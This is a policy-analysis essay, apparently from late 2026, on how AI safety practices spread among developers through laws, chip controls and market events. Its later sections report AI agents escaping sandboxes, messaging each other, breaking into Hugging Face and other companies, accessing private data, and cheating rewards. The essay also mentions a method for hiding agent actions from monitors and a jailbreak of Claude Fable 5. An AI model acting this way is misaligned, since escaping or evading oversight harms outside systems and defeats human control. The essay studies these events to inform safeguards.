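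Anthropic has come closer, and METR's first reports show that METR can evaluate the company with at least some independence. Three weeks after Anthropic announced the access, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But it publicly disagreed with the company by finding it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Still, Mowshowitz thinks neither company provides the full access it promised.

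#### Why OpenAI started its programme

Imitation explains the November programme less well than it explains the September pledge. OpenAI's announcement linked the programme to the White House Accord and, as Mowshowitz notes, did not mention Altman's promise. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says that OpenAI admitted political pressure had forced it to act, but the passage it quotes says only that the assessments support OpenAI's commitments under the accord.

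California sued OpenAI over its safety record in the same week. The lawsuit can't have started the process, because Reuters had reported a month earlier that OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating over what outside reviewers could publish. The lawsuit could still have affected the timing or tone of the announcement.

Comparing OpenAI with the other signatories is a better test. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the same accord but had not matched Anthropic's pledge. If they bring in evaluators as quickly as OpenAI did, the accord is the more likely reason OpenAI did so. If they take much longer, Altman's direct response to Anthropic probably made a difference, though OpenAI may also have moved faster because it had the most damaging incident.

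METR may also be spreading the practice. It works inside both companies, and in October it published general conditions for such work, including private interviews with staff and openness about redactions. An evaluator that gets good terms at one company can ask the next for the same terms, whether or not the two companies follow what the other does.

### What slows copying

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". This is a sensible precaution if the evidence describes how to automate research. But the same evidence might have persuaded a rival that it needs stronger protections, so keeping it secret can slow the spread of safety practices as well as capability.

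Cost is another obstacle. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* says Anthropic is paying Accenture, one of its evaluators, $1 billion over five years. Few developers could afford that. METR says it raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, and the article reports that METR claims to take no money from AI companies, so some outside evaluation may require mainly staff time from a developer. The article also questions METR's independence because of personal and funding links between its donors and Anthropic. METR's public disagreement with Anthropic somewhat eases that worry, but Reuters reports a broader concern among experts that the companies choose their own evaluators.

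Competition also can't reward a practice that nobody outside the company sees. A job candidate can praise Anthropic's interpretability team because its work is public, but hardly anyone outside can compare how well two companies guard their model weights. So we should expect published policies and named teams to spread faster than internal security, even if security prevents more harm. Embedded evaluators could reduce this problem by confirming that a private practice exists without revealing how it works.

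#### Fear of antitrust law

Some safety work requires companies to cooperate, which may expose them to antitrust law. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans agreements that restrain trade (Felstead 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*). Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as automatically illegal. For most others, they weigh the benefits to competition against the harms.

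An agreement to pause development when a model proves dangerous is a hard case under antitrust law, because a court could see it as rivals agreeing to restrict output. Sharing test methods or incident reports is easier to defend, but legal uncertainty can still deter a cautious legal department. In December 2024, the American antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which had described some forms of collaboration that were legally safe. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models that had already been released. Felstead suggests they may have feared that sharing unreleased models would attract regulators' attention.

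He proposes several remedies. Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which limits the damages that joint research ventures can face but does not cover agreements to restrict output. A narrow exception could allow temporary, reviewable pauses tied to a specific danger. Congress could also extend the antitrust exemption that companies already have for sharing information about cyber threats. Without new legislation, the agencies could issue new guidelines, or companies could ask the Justice Department to review a particular plan in advance.

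Amodei has said that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging", and The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes his plan as including an antitrust waiver. The American Conservative objects that coordination would create a cartel that protects Anthropic from newer companies. This objection is reasonable if the waiver lets companies agree on how fast to develop AI, but much weaker if it covers only test results and incidents.

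Antitrust law is a poor excuse for failing to copy a published practice. The Sherman Act concerns agreements, and a company that reads a rival's framework and writes its own has not agreed to anything. Antitrust fears can help explain why companies don't pause together or share unreleased models, but not why Mistral has no safety framework.

### Whether a careful leader speeds up the race

Even if Anthropic causes its rivals to adopt safety practices, it might also cause them to build dangerous models sooner. Amodei acknowledges this tension, writing that a leading company can do more to raise others' standards, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic induces others to race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as well as towards better safety.

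In the exposure formula, a careful leader that acts when its own model becomes dangerous helps a follower's users only if it shortens the adoption lag by more than it shortens the capability lag. Suppose a safeguard would take 17 months to reach the follower without this leader, and the capability would take 8, leaving the follower's users exposed for 9 months. If the leader's example cuts the adoption lag to 12 months and fiercer competition cuts the capability lag to 4, exposure falls to 8 months. But if the adoption lag falls only to 14 months and the capability lag still falls to 4, exposure rises to 10 months.

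If only the leader speeds up, followers fall further behind and the capability lag grows. The lag shrinks when followers respond by investing more, copying the leader's methods or training on its models' outputs. If everyone speeds up equally, the exposure window stays the same length but the danger arrives earlier, which gives governments and researchers less time to prepare.

The evidence that Anthropic has this effect is suggestive. OpenAI released a model with hacking skills comparable to those of Claude Mythos Preview within weeks, though it must have been developing that model already. If the accusations that Chinese developers trained on Claude's outputs are true, Anthropic's products directly helped its followers catch up. Karpf points to two consecutive profitable quarters and a claimed market of $30 trillion as signs of how hard Anthropic is competing. According to the Bulgarian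 news report *Страх от загуба на контрол*, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, between Amodei's two essays on slowing down.

#### Anthropic's reply

Amodei denies that the race to the top means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". He says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead for its mission, and that its record supports the strategy overall. He also thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Without Anthropic, at least some of its researchers and investors would presumably have gone to other AI companies. If rivals would have pushed just as hard without Anthropic, it has contributed little to the race.

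The most concrete recent example of restraint is a delay to Anthropic's next model. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that the company pushed back the start of training by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others are due to follow. The delay sets Anthropic back, but a rival will take longer to reach the next dangerous capability only if it slows down too. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control" instead of slowing it down.

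Much of the disagreement is about whether Anthropic needs to lead. Amodei concedes in a footnote that the race to the top still works when Anthropic is behind, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz takes this as a reason not to race for first place. The history of safety frameworks gives him some support. OpenAI's GPT-4 was still the strongest model available when Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its own within three months. But no other company seems to have rushed to copy G42's promise of annual outside audits or Naver's promise of quarterly tests. A company probably has to be close enough to the frontier for rivals to notice it, but it probably doesn't have to lead.

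### How far the data can decide

Dated records are better for ruling out causes than for measuring their effects. They show that no legal duty prompted OpenAI's first framework and that the California lawsuit didn't start its evaluator programme. They can't show how much earlier OpenAI acted because of Anthropic's example, since nobody knows when it would have acted otherwise. More statistics won't help much either, because the six frameworks published in February 2025 were responses to the same deadline, which makes them closer to one piece of evidence than to six.

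Internal documents would be more useful. An email in which executives discuss losing recruits to Anthropic would be strong evidence for Amodei's account, and a draft framework from before September 2023 would be strong evidence against it. California's lawsuit may make some of OpenAI's records public.

The acceleration objection is even harder to test, because it depends on how the whole industry would have developed without Anthropic. Researchers could check whether rivals bring releases forward or raise more money after an Anthropic launch, but they would still have to separate Anthropic's influence from that of every other competitor.

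Evaluators can test for imitation more cleanly when a practice is just beginning. Anthropic plans to try waiting 14 days after it finishes training an advanced model before using that model in research to improve later ones. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Evaluators could ask every major developer now whether it has a similar rule, and record which bills and summit deadlines are approaching. If OpenAI introduces a 14-day wait while no bill is close to passing, imitation will be the natural explanation. If several companies introduce 60-day waits shortly before a vote, they are probably preparing for the law.

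## Laws and government orders that change either speed

Governments can act on both lags in the exposure formula. A law that requires a safeguard can shorten the adoption lag, and a restriction on chips or on access to a model can lengthen the capability lag. The effect often depends on details such as a threshold or a starting date, so it helps to ask the same four questions about every measure:

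1. Whom does it cover? For a given danger, list the developers that meet the legal definition.
2. Which number does it change? It may alter the date of the leader's safeguard (a), the capability lag (C) or the adoption lag (S).
3. When does it bind? A duty may begin a year before anyone can enforce it, and an order may end after a few weeks.
4. Whom does it miss? If an attacker needs only one unprotected model, the developers outside the law matter most.

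The answers give a new exposure window, W = a + S − C, for each follower.

### Four laws that require safety practices

The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. The provider must then test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply, and companies that sign it agree to write a safety framework and send the European Commission a report on each model. Meta declined to sign in 2025 but must still comply with the Act.

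California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act follow the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). In all three states, the main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and earn more than $500 million a year.

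| Law | Duties begin | Months after Anthropic's first framework | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | 23 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | 28 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | 40 | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Illinois Act | January 2027, with audits from January 2028 | 40 (52 for audits) | Higher for repeat violations |

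The median follower among the Seoul signatories published a framework after 17 months, before any of these laws applied. The laws came too late to explain most first frameworks, but they can apply to companies that never published one and stop the others from withdrawing theirs. California also requires developers that materially change their frameworks to publish the new version and their reasons for the change within 30 days. This is close to the change log SaferAI recommended.

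A legal duty to adopt a safety practice doesn't always produce a public date of adoption. Mistral signed the EU code, but in June 2026 the Future of Life Institute found no published framework from it. The code lets companies give their full framework to the Commission and publish only a summary where necessary, so Mistral may have a framework that outsiders can't see.

From 2028, large developers in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they follow their own frameworks. Neither California nor New York has a clear way to check this, according to the law firm Akerman. Large developers in Illinois must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). California allows 15 days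 for ordinary reports.

The audits could expose a company that has published a safeguard but never switched it on. However, they begin a year after the Illinois law takes effect. With a capability lag of four to seven months, a follower could catch up with the frontier about twice in that year.

#### A window under the EU Act

Z.ai's service is a useful test of what a law can change. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and announced safeguards for the service 59 days later, on 14 August. The test assumes that GLM-5.2 is above the EU's threshold, that Z.ai offers it in Europe, and that the duty to reduce risk requires a hacking filter.

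| Case | Adoption lag | Exposure window |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai acts as it did | 6.3 months | 59 days |
| Z.ai complies once the Commission can fine it (2 August) | 5.9 months | 47 days |
| Z.ai complies when it releases the model | 4.3 months | 0 days |
| Someone uses a downloaded copy | None to measure | Unlimited |

The capability lag is 4.3 months in the first three cases. Enforcement alone would have shortened the window by 12 days, but a company that took the duty seriously from the start would have had no window on its service. The Commission can order a provider to withdraw a dangerous model, but the order would not affect copies people had already downloaded.

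### Developers below the thresholds

Computing thresholds are easy to check, but they become less useful as training requires less computation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's training exceeded the EU threshold. Three months later, the updated DeepSeek R1 matched its score on Epoch's index, but its training used less than half the threshold amount. A law based on training computation can therefore cover a leading model but miss a later one with the same capability.

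The same thing can happen under the state laws. Suppose a leader trains a dangerous model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and the computation needed falls by a factor of 2.8 per year, as Epoch's figures for GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 imply. A follower one year behind needs only about 7 × 10²⁵ operations, so it has no duties under any of the three laws.

Lawmakers anticipated some of this. The Commission can classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year. Both remedies work only if officials notice the model and act before the exposure window has passed.

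Under the revenue test, frontier developers earning less than $500 million face less stringent transparency reporting requirements and don't have to publish a framework, according to a legislative analysis by the California State Assembly. This protects small companies from heavy paperwork. But a small company can release open weights worldwide, so its revenue is a poor guide to the harm its model could do. A state may also struggle to collect a fine from a foreign developer with no American assets.

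### How a fine can reward vague promises

California can fine a developer for breaking the framework that the developer wrote. A promise to "consider appropriate measures" is almost impossible to break, unlike a promise to pause at a defined threshold, so the law may encourage companies to write weaker frameworks, which followers might then copy.

The incentive depends on the size of the fine. If a company sees a 10 percent chance of breaking a firm promise and paying the maximum penalty once, the promise has an expected cost of $100,000, or 0.02 percent of revenue for the smallest company subject to the full duties. Lawyers may still prefer vague wording, because a finding that a company broke its own safety rules could damage its reputation or help someone sue it.

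If legislators raise the penalty but still let companies write their own promises, companies have more reason to word them vaguely. An early version of SB 53 set the penalty at $10 million. The EU partly avoids this problem because its Act requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks whatever their own documents promise, so its much larger fines give companies less reason to promise little.

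The state laws do set a minimum for what a framework covers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* requires a framework to address the security of unreleased model weights, incident response and the risks of using a model inside the company, including the risk that the model gets around oversight. But a company can address these subjects in general terms, and an auditor who checks only whether the company kept its promises would then find little to object to.

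There is little evidence so far that SB 53 has weakened frameworks. xAI and Google DeepMind loosened theirs in August and September 2025, before Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, though the legislature had been considering it since January. After the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but it gave other reasons. It also keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, so breaking a promise that appears only in its Responsible Scaling Policy presumably wouldn't lead to a fine. Other companies could use the same arrangement to retain ambitious promises without legal risk.

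A better test would count changes from "will" to "may" in successive frameworks, before and after each law took effect. If a law makes frameworks vaguer, companies with full duties under it should make more of these changes than companies it doesn't cover.

### Chip controls

Export controls require a government licence to sell certain goods or technology abroad. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, which limits Chinese developers' computing power and should lengthen their capability lag.

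US policy on chip exports to China has changed several times. In December 2025, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. Counting approvals as deliveries would greatly overestimate how much computing power Chinese developers had gained.

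On 16 November, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule against a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. Members of Congress want to add chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. Under one proposal, Chinese companies could never buy the most advanced chips or use them remotely.

#### How much time a control might buy

The falling cost of training gives a rough way to turn lost computing power into months. If a follower has k times less computing power than it would otherwise have, and the computation needed falls by a factor of 2.8 a year, it must wait

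12 × ln(k) / ln(2.8) months

for better methods to make up the difference. A 20 percent cut means k = 1.25, which gives a delay of 2.6 months. The table applies this to Z.ai's service, with the adoption lag fixed at 6.3 months and the leader acting when its own model becomes dangerous.

| Computing power lost | Delay | Capability lag | Exposure window |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.3 months | 2.0 months |
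| 20% | 2.6 months | 6.9 months | None; safeguard arrives 0.6 months early |
| 50% | 8.1 months | 12.4 months | None; safeguard arrives 6.1 months early |

If looser controls instead gave Z.ai 25 percent more computing power, the capability lag would fall to 1.7 months and the window would grow to 4.6 months.

These results probably overstate what controls achieve. They assume that Z.ai can't make up the shortage in other ways, and that it adds safeguards on the same date however late its model arrives. But Z.ai introduced its safeguards when it launched a stronger model. If a follower adds safeguards only once its own model is dangerous, delaying the model also delays the safeguards, so the control postpones the exposure window without shortening it. For downloaded copies, the window starts later but still has no end.

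Some developers may also escape the controls. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts* reports that Z.ai purportedly trained GLM-5.2 entirely on Huawei chips. If so, tighter limits on Nvidia's sales would have done little to delay that model directly, although China's limited chip production could still have held it back. Z.ai also says that all of GLM-5.3's gains came from post-training, which suggests that improving a model doesn't always require a large new training run.

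The controls may have encouraged Chinese companies to develop alternatives. *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) notes that China's effort to become self-sufficient in technology picked up after the 2022 restrictions. A control can therefore lengthen the capability lag for several years and then become less effective as domestic chips improve.

### Action against distillation

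Restricting access to a leading model could also lengthen the capability lag by making it harder to train on the model's outputs. OpenAI and Anthropic already refuse to offer their models in China, yet both have accused Chinese developers of distilling them. Another formal ban would achieve little unless companies could identify the people behind their accounts.

This is difficult because a developer could buy the tokens needed for distillation through hundreds of accounts, none of them unusually large. Gordon gives a price of $50 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5. At that price, the 4 billion tokens needed to distill a model like DeepSeek's R1 would cost $200,000 in total.

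Identity checks on heavy users and penalties for resellers would make it harder to collect a model's outputs. These measures could affect only future models, since nobody can take back outputs that a follower has already collected. A legal ban would also not shorten the adoption lag, because slowing a follower's training gives it no new reason to protect its model.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

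In June 2026, the United States restricted access to finished models. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, with strong safeguards against hacking. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to selected organisations. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to either model, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known American export control on a particular frontier model.

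Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. With their method, the model found several software flaws and wrote code to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that many weaker models, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit. If that is right, almost everything the suspension denied attackers was available elsewhere.

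Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, though the company says CAISI tested the safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. A senior official blamed the order on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

The order had a limited effect on the exposure formula because it covered only one leader and lasted less than three weeks. It didn't stop any follower from training a model, and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 four days after the order began. It could have slowed a follower that was distilling Fable 5, but only briefly.

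It may have had more effect on safeguards. Before the models returned, Anthropic trained a classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for judging jailbreaks, based on how much a technique adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, and how easy it is to find and use.

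A shared severity scale could help governments distinguish a minor flaw from an emergency. Without one, orders like this could discourage the testing that finds flaws, because a partner's report may lead the government to take a product off the market. In its statement on the directive, Anthropic supported letting the government block unsafe releases but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

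#### Whether users moved to open-weight models

Restricting a closed model may reduce the share of AI use that has any safeguards if users switch to an open-weight model in response. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) looked for this shift on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies. It concluded that GLM had taken most of the share that Anthropic lost.

| Share of OpenRouter traffic | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
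|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| GLM | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek, MiniMax, Tencent and Xiaomi combined | 66.8% | 67.6% | 62.5% | 59.1% |

The figures don't support such a firm conclusion. Shares don't show which users switched, and GLM-5.2 came out in the same week that the suspension's first effects appeared. The other four Chinese developers together lost 8.5 points between the second and fourth weeks, far more than Anthropic's 3.1, so most of GLM's users may have come from them.

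Anthropic's traffic also grew, from 4.6 trillion tokens in the first week (based on its share of a total of about 24 trillion) to 5.6 trillion in the fourth. That was lower than in the week of Fable 5's launch, but not lower than in the week before the launch.

Even the zeros for GLM are doubtful, because the share table appears to count only GLM-5.2. The study's daily data show an older model, GLM-5.1, handling about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, or nearly 2 percent of traffic. Omitting it would exaggerate GLM's rise.

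OpenRouter's customers can switch models unusually easily, so they aren't typical of companies that buy from one provider. And a legitimate programmer who moves to GLM creates little danger. To tell whether the suspension increased exposure, we'd need to know what malicious users did.

The longer-term effect may be larger. Paul Triolo, a technology policy adviser, told Fortune that companies and governments would explore models from outside the United States until the rules became clearer. If this brings more money to open-weight developers, they could build their next models sooner. A measure meant to limit a dangerous capability would then shorten the capability lag.

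### Voluntary schemes

The United States has also asked developers of closed models to cooperate without a law requiring it. Anthropic says it worked with officials on the approach set out in a 2 June executive order. It has since promised to give the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, so that officials can test the models and their safeguards before broad release. The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

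Such a review can improve a leader's safeguard, but it may lengthen a follower's exposure window. Suppose the capability lag is four months, the adoption lag is six months, and the leader launches its model and safeguard together, so the window is two months. If a review delays the launch by one month and the follower keeps its schedule, the capability lag falls to three months. The adoption lag stays at six months if the follower can copy the safeguard only after the launch, so the window grows to three months. The leader could avoid this by sharing the safeguard's design during the review.

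The White House Accord of September 2026 covers internal controls, board oversight and outside audits. All six signatories already had safety frameworks. The accord may shorten the time these companies take to adopt outside evaluation, but it does not cover DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, and it has no legal penalties.

Chinese developers are more likely to respond to their own government. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two countries agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue. Talks alone change neither lag, but they could matter if they led China to require safety tests before developers release open weights. Such tests would prevent the release of dangerous weights, which no later rule can undo.

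### Federal pre-emption

Congress could still override, or pre-empt, the state laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) proposed requiring audits of frontier developers and overriding state AI laws for three years. Their FRONTIER Act followed in July. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

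The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both houses, and Trahan is now rewriting the bill. On 19 November, she published a summary that calls for "floor preemption", which would let state laws stricter than the federal one remain in force. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that she has not released the full text. Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes.

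A federal law that overrode Illinois's audits without replacing them could cancel them before the first one takes place. If followers take four to seven months to catch up with the frontier, they could do so five to nine times during a three-year freeze, before states could respond to a new danger. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, made a similar objection in Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

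Technology companies reply that differing state rules are costly, especially for small businesses. Their case is weaker for frontier safety than for subjects such as age verification, because California, New York and Illinois have largely copied one another's laws and exempt smaller developers from the main requirements. Many defenders of state power also accept a federal role in frontier safety. Fiefia wants the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and on 22 November the National Governors Association took a similar position on risks of national scope.

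A federal minimum standard could shorten the adoption lag in every state at once, but it would need a better threshold to cover more followers. The FRONTIER Act's threshold is 10²⁶ operations, so the Act would miss the same models, trained with less compute, that the state laws miss.

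## Market events and incidents that change either speed

Accidents, customers and competitors can change the two lags as much as laws can. A frightening accident may persuade several companies to adopt a safeguard within weeks, while a cheap rival may make them think they can't afford it. As with laws, it matters which lag changes, for which developers and for how long. The accident with the fullest public record is the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face.

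### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, using weaker safeguards than it applies to its customers' models. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Agents stuck on such tasks escaped their sandbox (an isolated test environment), exchanged messages through an internal server and searched for answers online. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never intended to release.

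In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents passing messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related outage in July didn't understand what this meant. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July, nine days after the break-in began, and said so publicly the next day.

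OpenAI already had a relevant safeguard: it was monitoring models' written reasoning in many training runs and most internal coding work, but not in these evaluations. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident. Extending an existing safeguard to more of a company's work is easier than inventing one, so rivals with similar monitors could have quickly done the same.

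If the cyber lag of four to seven months applies here, open-weight developers will have models this capable between November 2026 and February 2027. These dates are rough because the lag is the time between releases, and OpenAI's model was never on sale. Those developers need monitoring in place before release, because a model can attack outsiders during testing.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

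OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then restored the work in stages. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned training run was still on hold.

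OpenAI also began requiring monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools in reinforcement learning or an evaluation. After the most serious alerts, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored work.

A second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI set AI agents to attack its own training environments. They found weaknesses in almost every service that still had an outside connection, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security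 risks*. The company now trains its frontier models without internet access and intends to keep doing so until it has adequate safeguards.

AI companies have paused at times, so Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* goes too far when it says they call for a slowdown but never seem to follow through. The pauses were short, though, at 25 days combined. Even if they had halted all progress, the loss at the frontier's recent pace would be about one point on Epoch's index, which is too little to detect reliably.

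If followers kept working, a 25-day delay to the leader would shorten a four-month capability lag to about 3.2 months. If the adoption lag stayed the same, the lag ratio would rise by about a quarter. But followers' exposure would grow only if the leader's safeguard also came later. The pause immediately reduces harm from the leader's own models, because those models aren't running.

Anthropic began reviewing its own test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar. It found three incidents, the earliest of which had gone unnoticed since April, and reported them on 30 July. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that OpenAI's disclosure prompted the review, which is unusually direct evidence of one company's conduct changing another's.

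Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused internal ones. It added a classifier that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. It also paused training for several weeks on higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks. By 31 August, most of this training had resumed, but some environments still needed manual review or a newer classifier.

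Other changes described in the same post came before the breach. In April, Anthropic froze its training environments for about a month and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Dating these changes from the August post would wrongly credit them to the incident.

The April work may matter more than the sandbox repairs. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged over 10 percent of its training environments for problems such as broken tasks or rewards a model could earn by cheating. It later deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where cheating was possible. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems, while none of the company's public models behaved as badly. A rival that copies only the monitoring would therefore miss a likely cause of the behaviour, although the experiment doesn't establish how much cheating contributed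 to the real incidents.

### How far the response spread

*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular, which ran some of the tests, told four AI companies in late July that their models had got into real systems because of the same problem. Anthropic disclosed its case within days. Google's incident happened in May, but the public learned of it only on 18 September, when The Wall Street Journal reported it.

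Google said its model stopped in all three cases after getting in. TechCentral.ie's *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies* quotes a Google executive saying the company had worked with its testing partner on changes to the partner's processes. She did not announce a training pause or new monitoring inside Google.

Irregular says it fixed all the known problems on its side. Such a repair can reach all of a vendor's clients at once, including those that announce nothing. Anthropic now sets rules for its outside testers, including no internet access by default, live monitoring and a check that each task has a solution. These rules could spread the same way, because a tester that rebuilds its systems for Anthropic has little reason to keep worse ones for other clients.

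Meta's models were also involved in the Irregular incidents, but Meta is not known to have paused training in response. Later reports about Meta and xAI describe problems but include little about what either company changed. Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* cites a Reuters review that found more than 24 internal Meta posts about unprompted actions by the company's Muse agent, including reading an employee's private Signal messages. Meta called these isolated incidents. The same article reports that two of xAI's agents made 31 attempts in five days to reach apps on staff accounts at NewCore. NewCore sells security for AI agents, so it has an interest in the finding.

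Chinese developers are even harder to assess. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights a month after the breach, but attributed the delay to the model's own hacking ability. No public evidence connects the curbs at Kimi or ByteDance's new safety department to the Hugging Face breach either.

| Developer | Change | First public date | Position in late November |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Wider monitoring of training and evaluations | 18 August | No announced withdrawal |
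| OpenAI | Two training pauses | 18 August; 25 September | Over; internet access blocked during frontier training |
| Anthropic | Live monitoring of evaluations; rules for testers | 31 August | No announced withdrawal |
| Anthropic | Paused evaluations and training environments | 31 August | Mostly over by the end of August |
| Google | Changes at its testing partner | 18 September | Partner reports repairs complete |
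| Meta, xAI, Chinese developers | No dated change tied to the breach | Unknown | Unknown |

OpenAI and Anthropic announced wider monitoring about two weeks apart. Any other developer that still lacked it on 1 December had an adoption lag of more than three months, though some may have adopted it without announcing it.

The pauses ended, but the monitoring and offline training appear to have lasted into late November. How well they work is less certain. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety evaluator, had found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had repaired the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. ITPro reports that one of METR's new assessments will examine monitoring during OpenAI's largest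 reinforcement learning run.

OpenAI also delayed GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers raised safety concerns, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026). *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company expects to "hit pause" again. A company that pauses whenever it finds a serious problem has a more lasting practice than one that pauses once, but outsiders need to observe several incidents to tell the difference.

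### What buyers notice

The breach led to little direct customer pressure on OpenAI because, according to the company, it affected neither customer data nor how its products worked. OpenAI later tested how often a model would attack infrastructure during the same hacking evaluation, and found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. The version that customers paid for was therefore much safer than the one that attacked Hugging Face.

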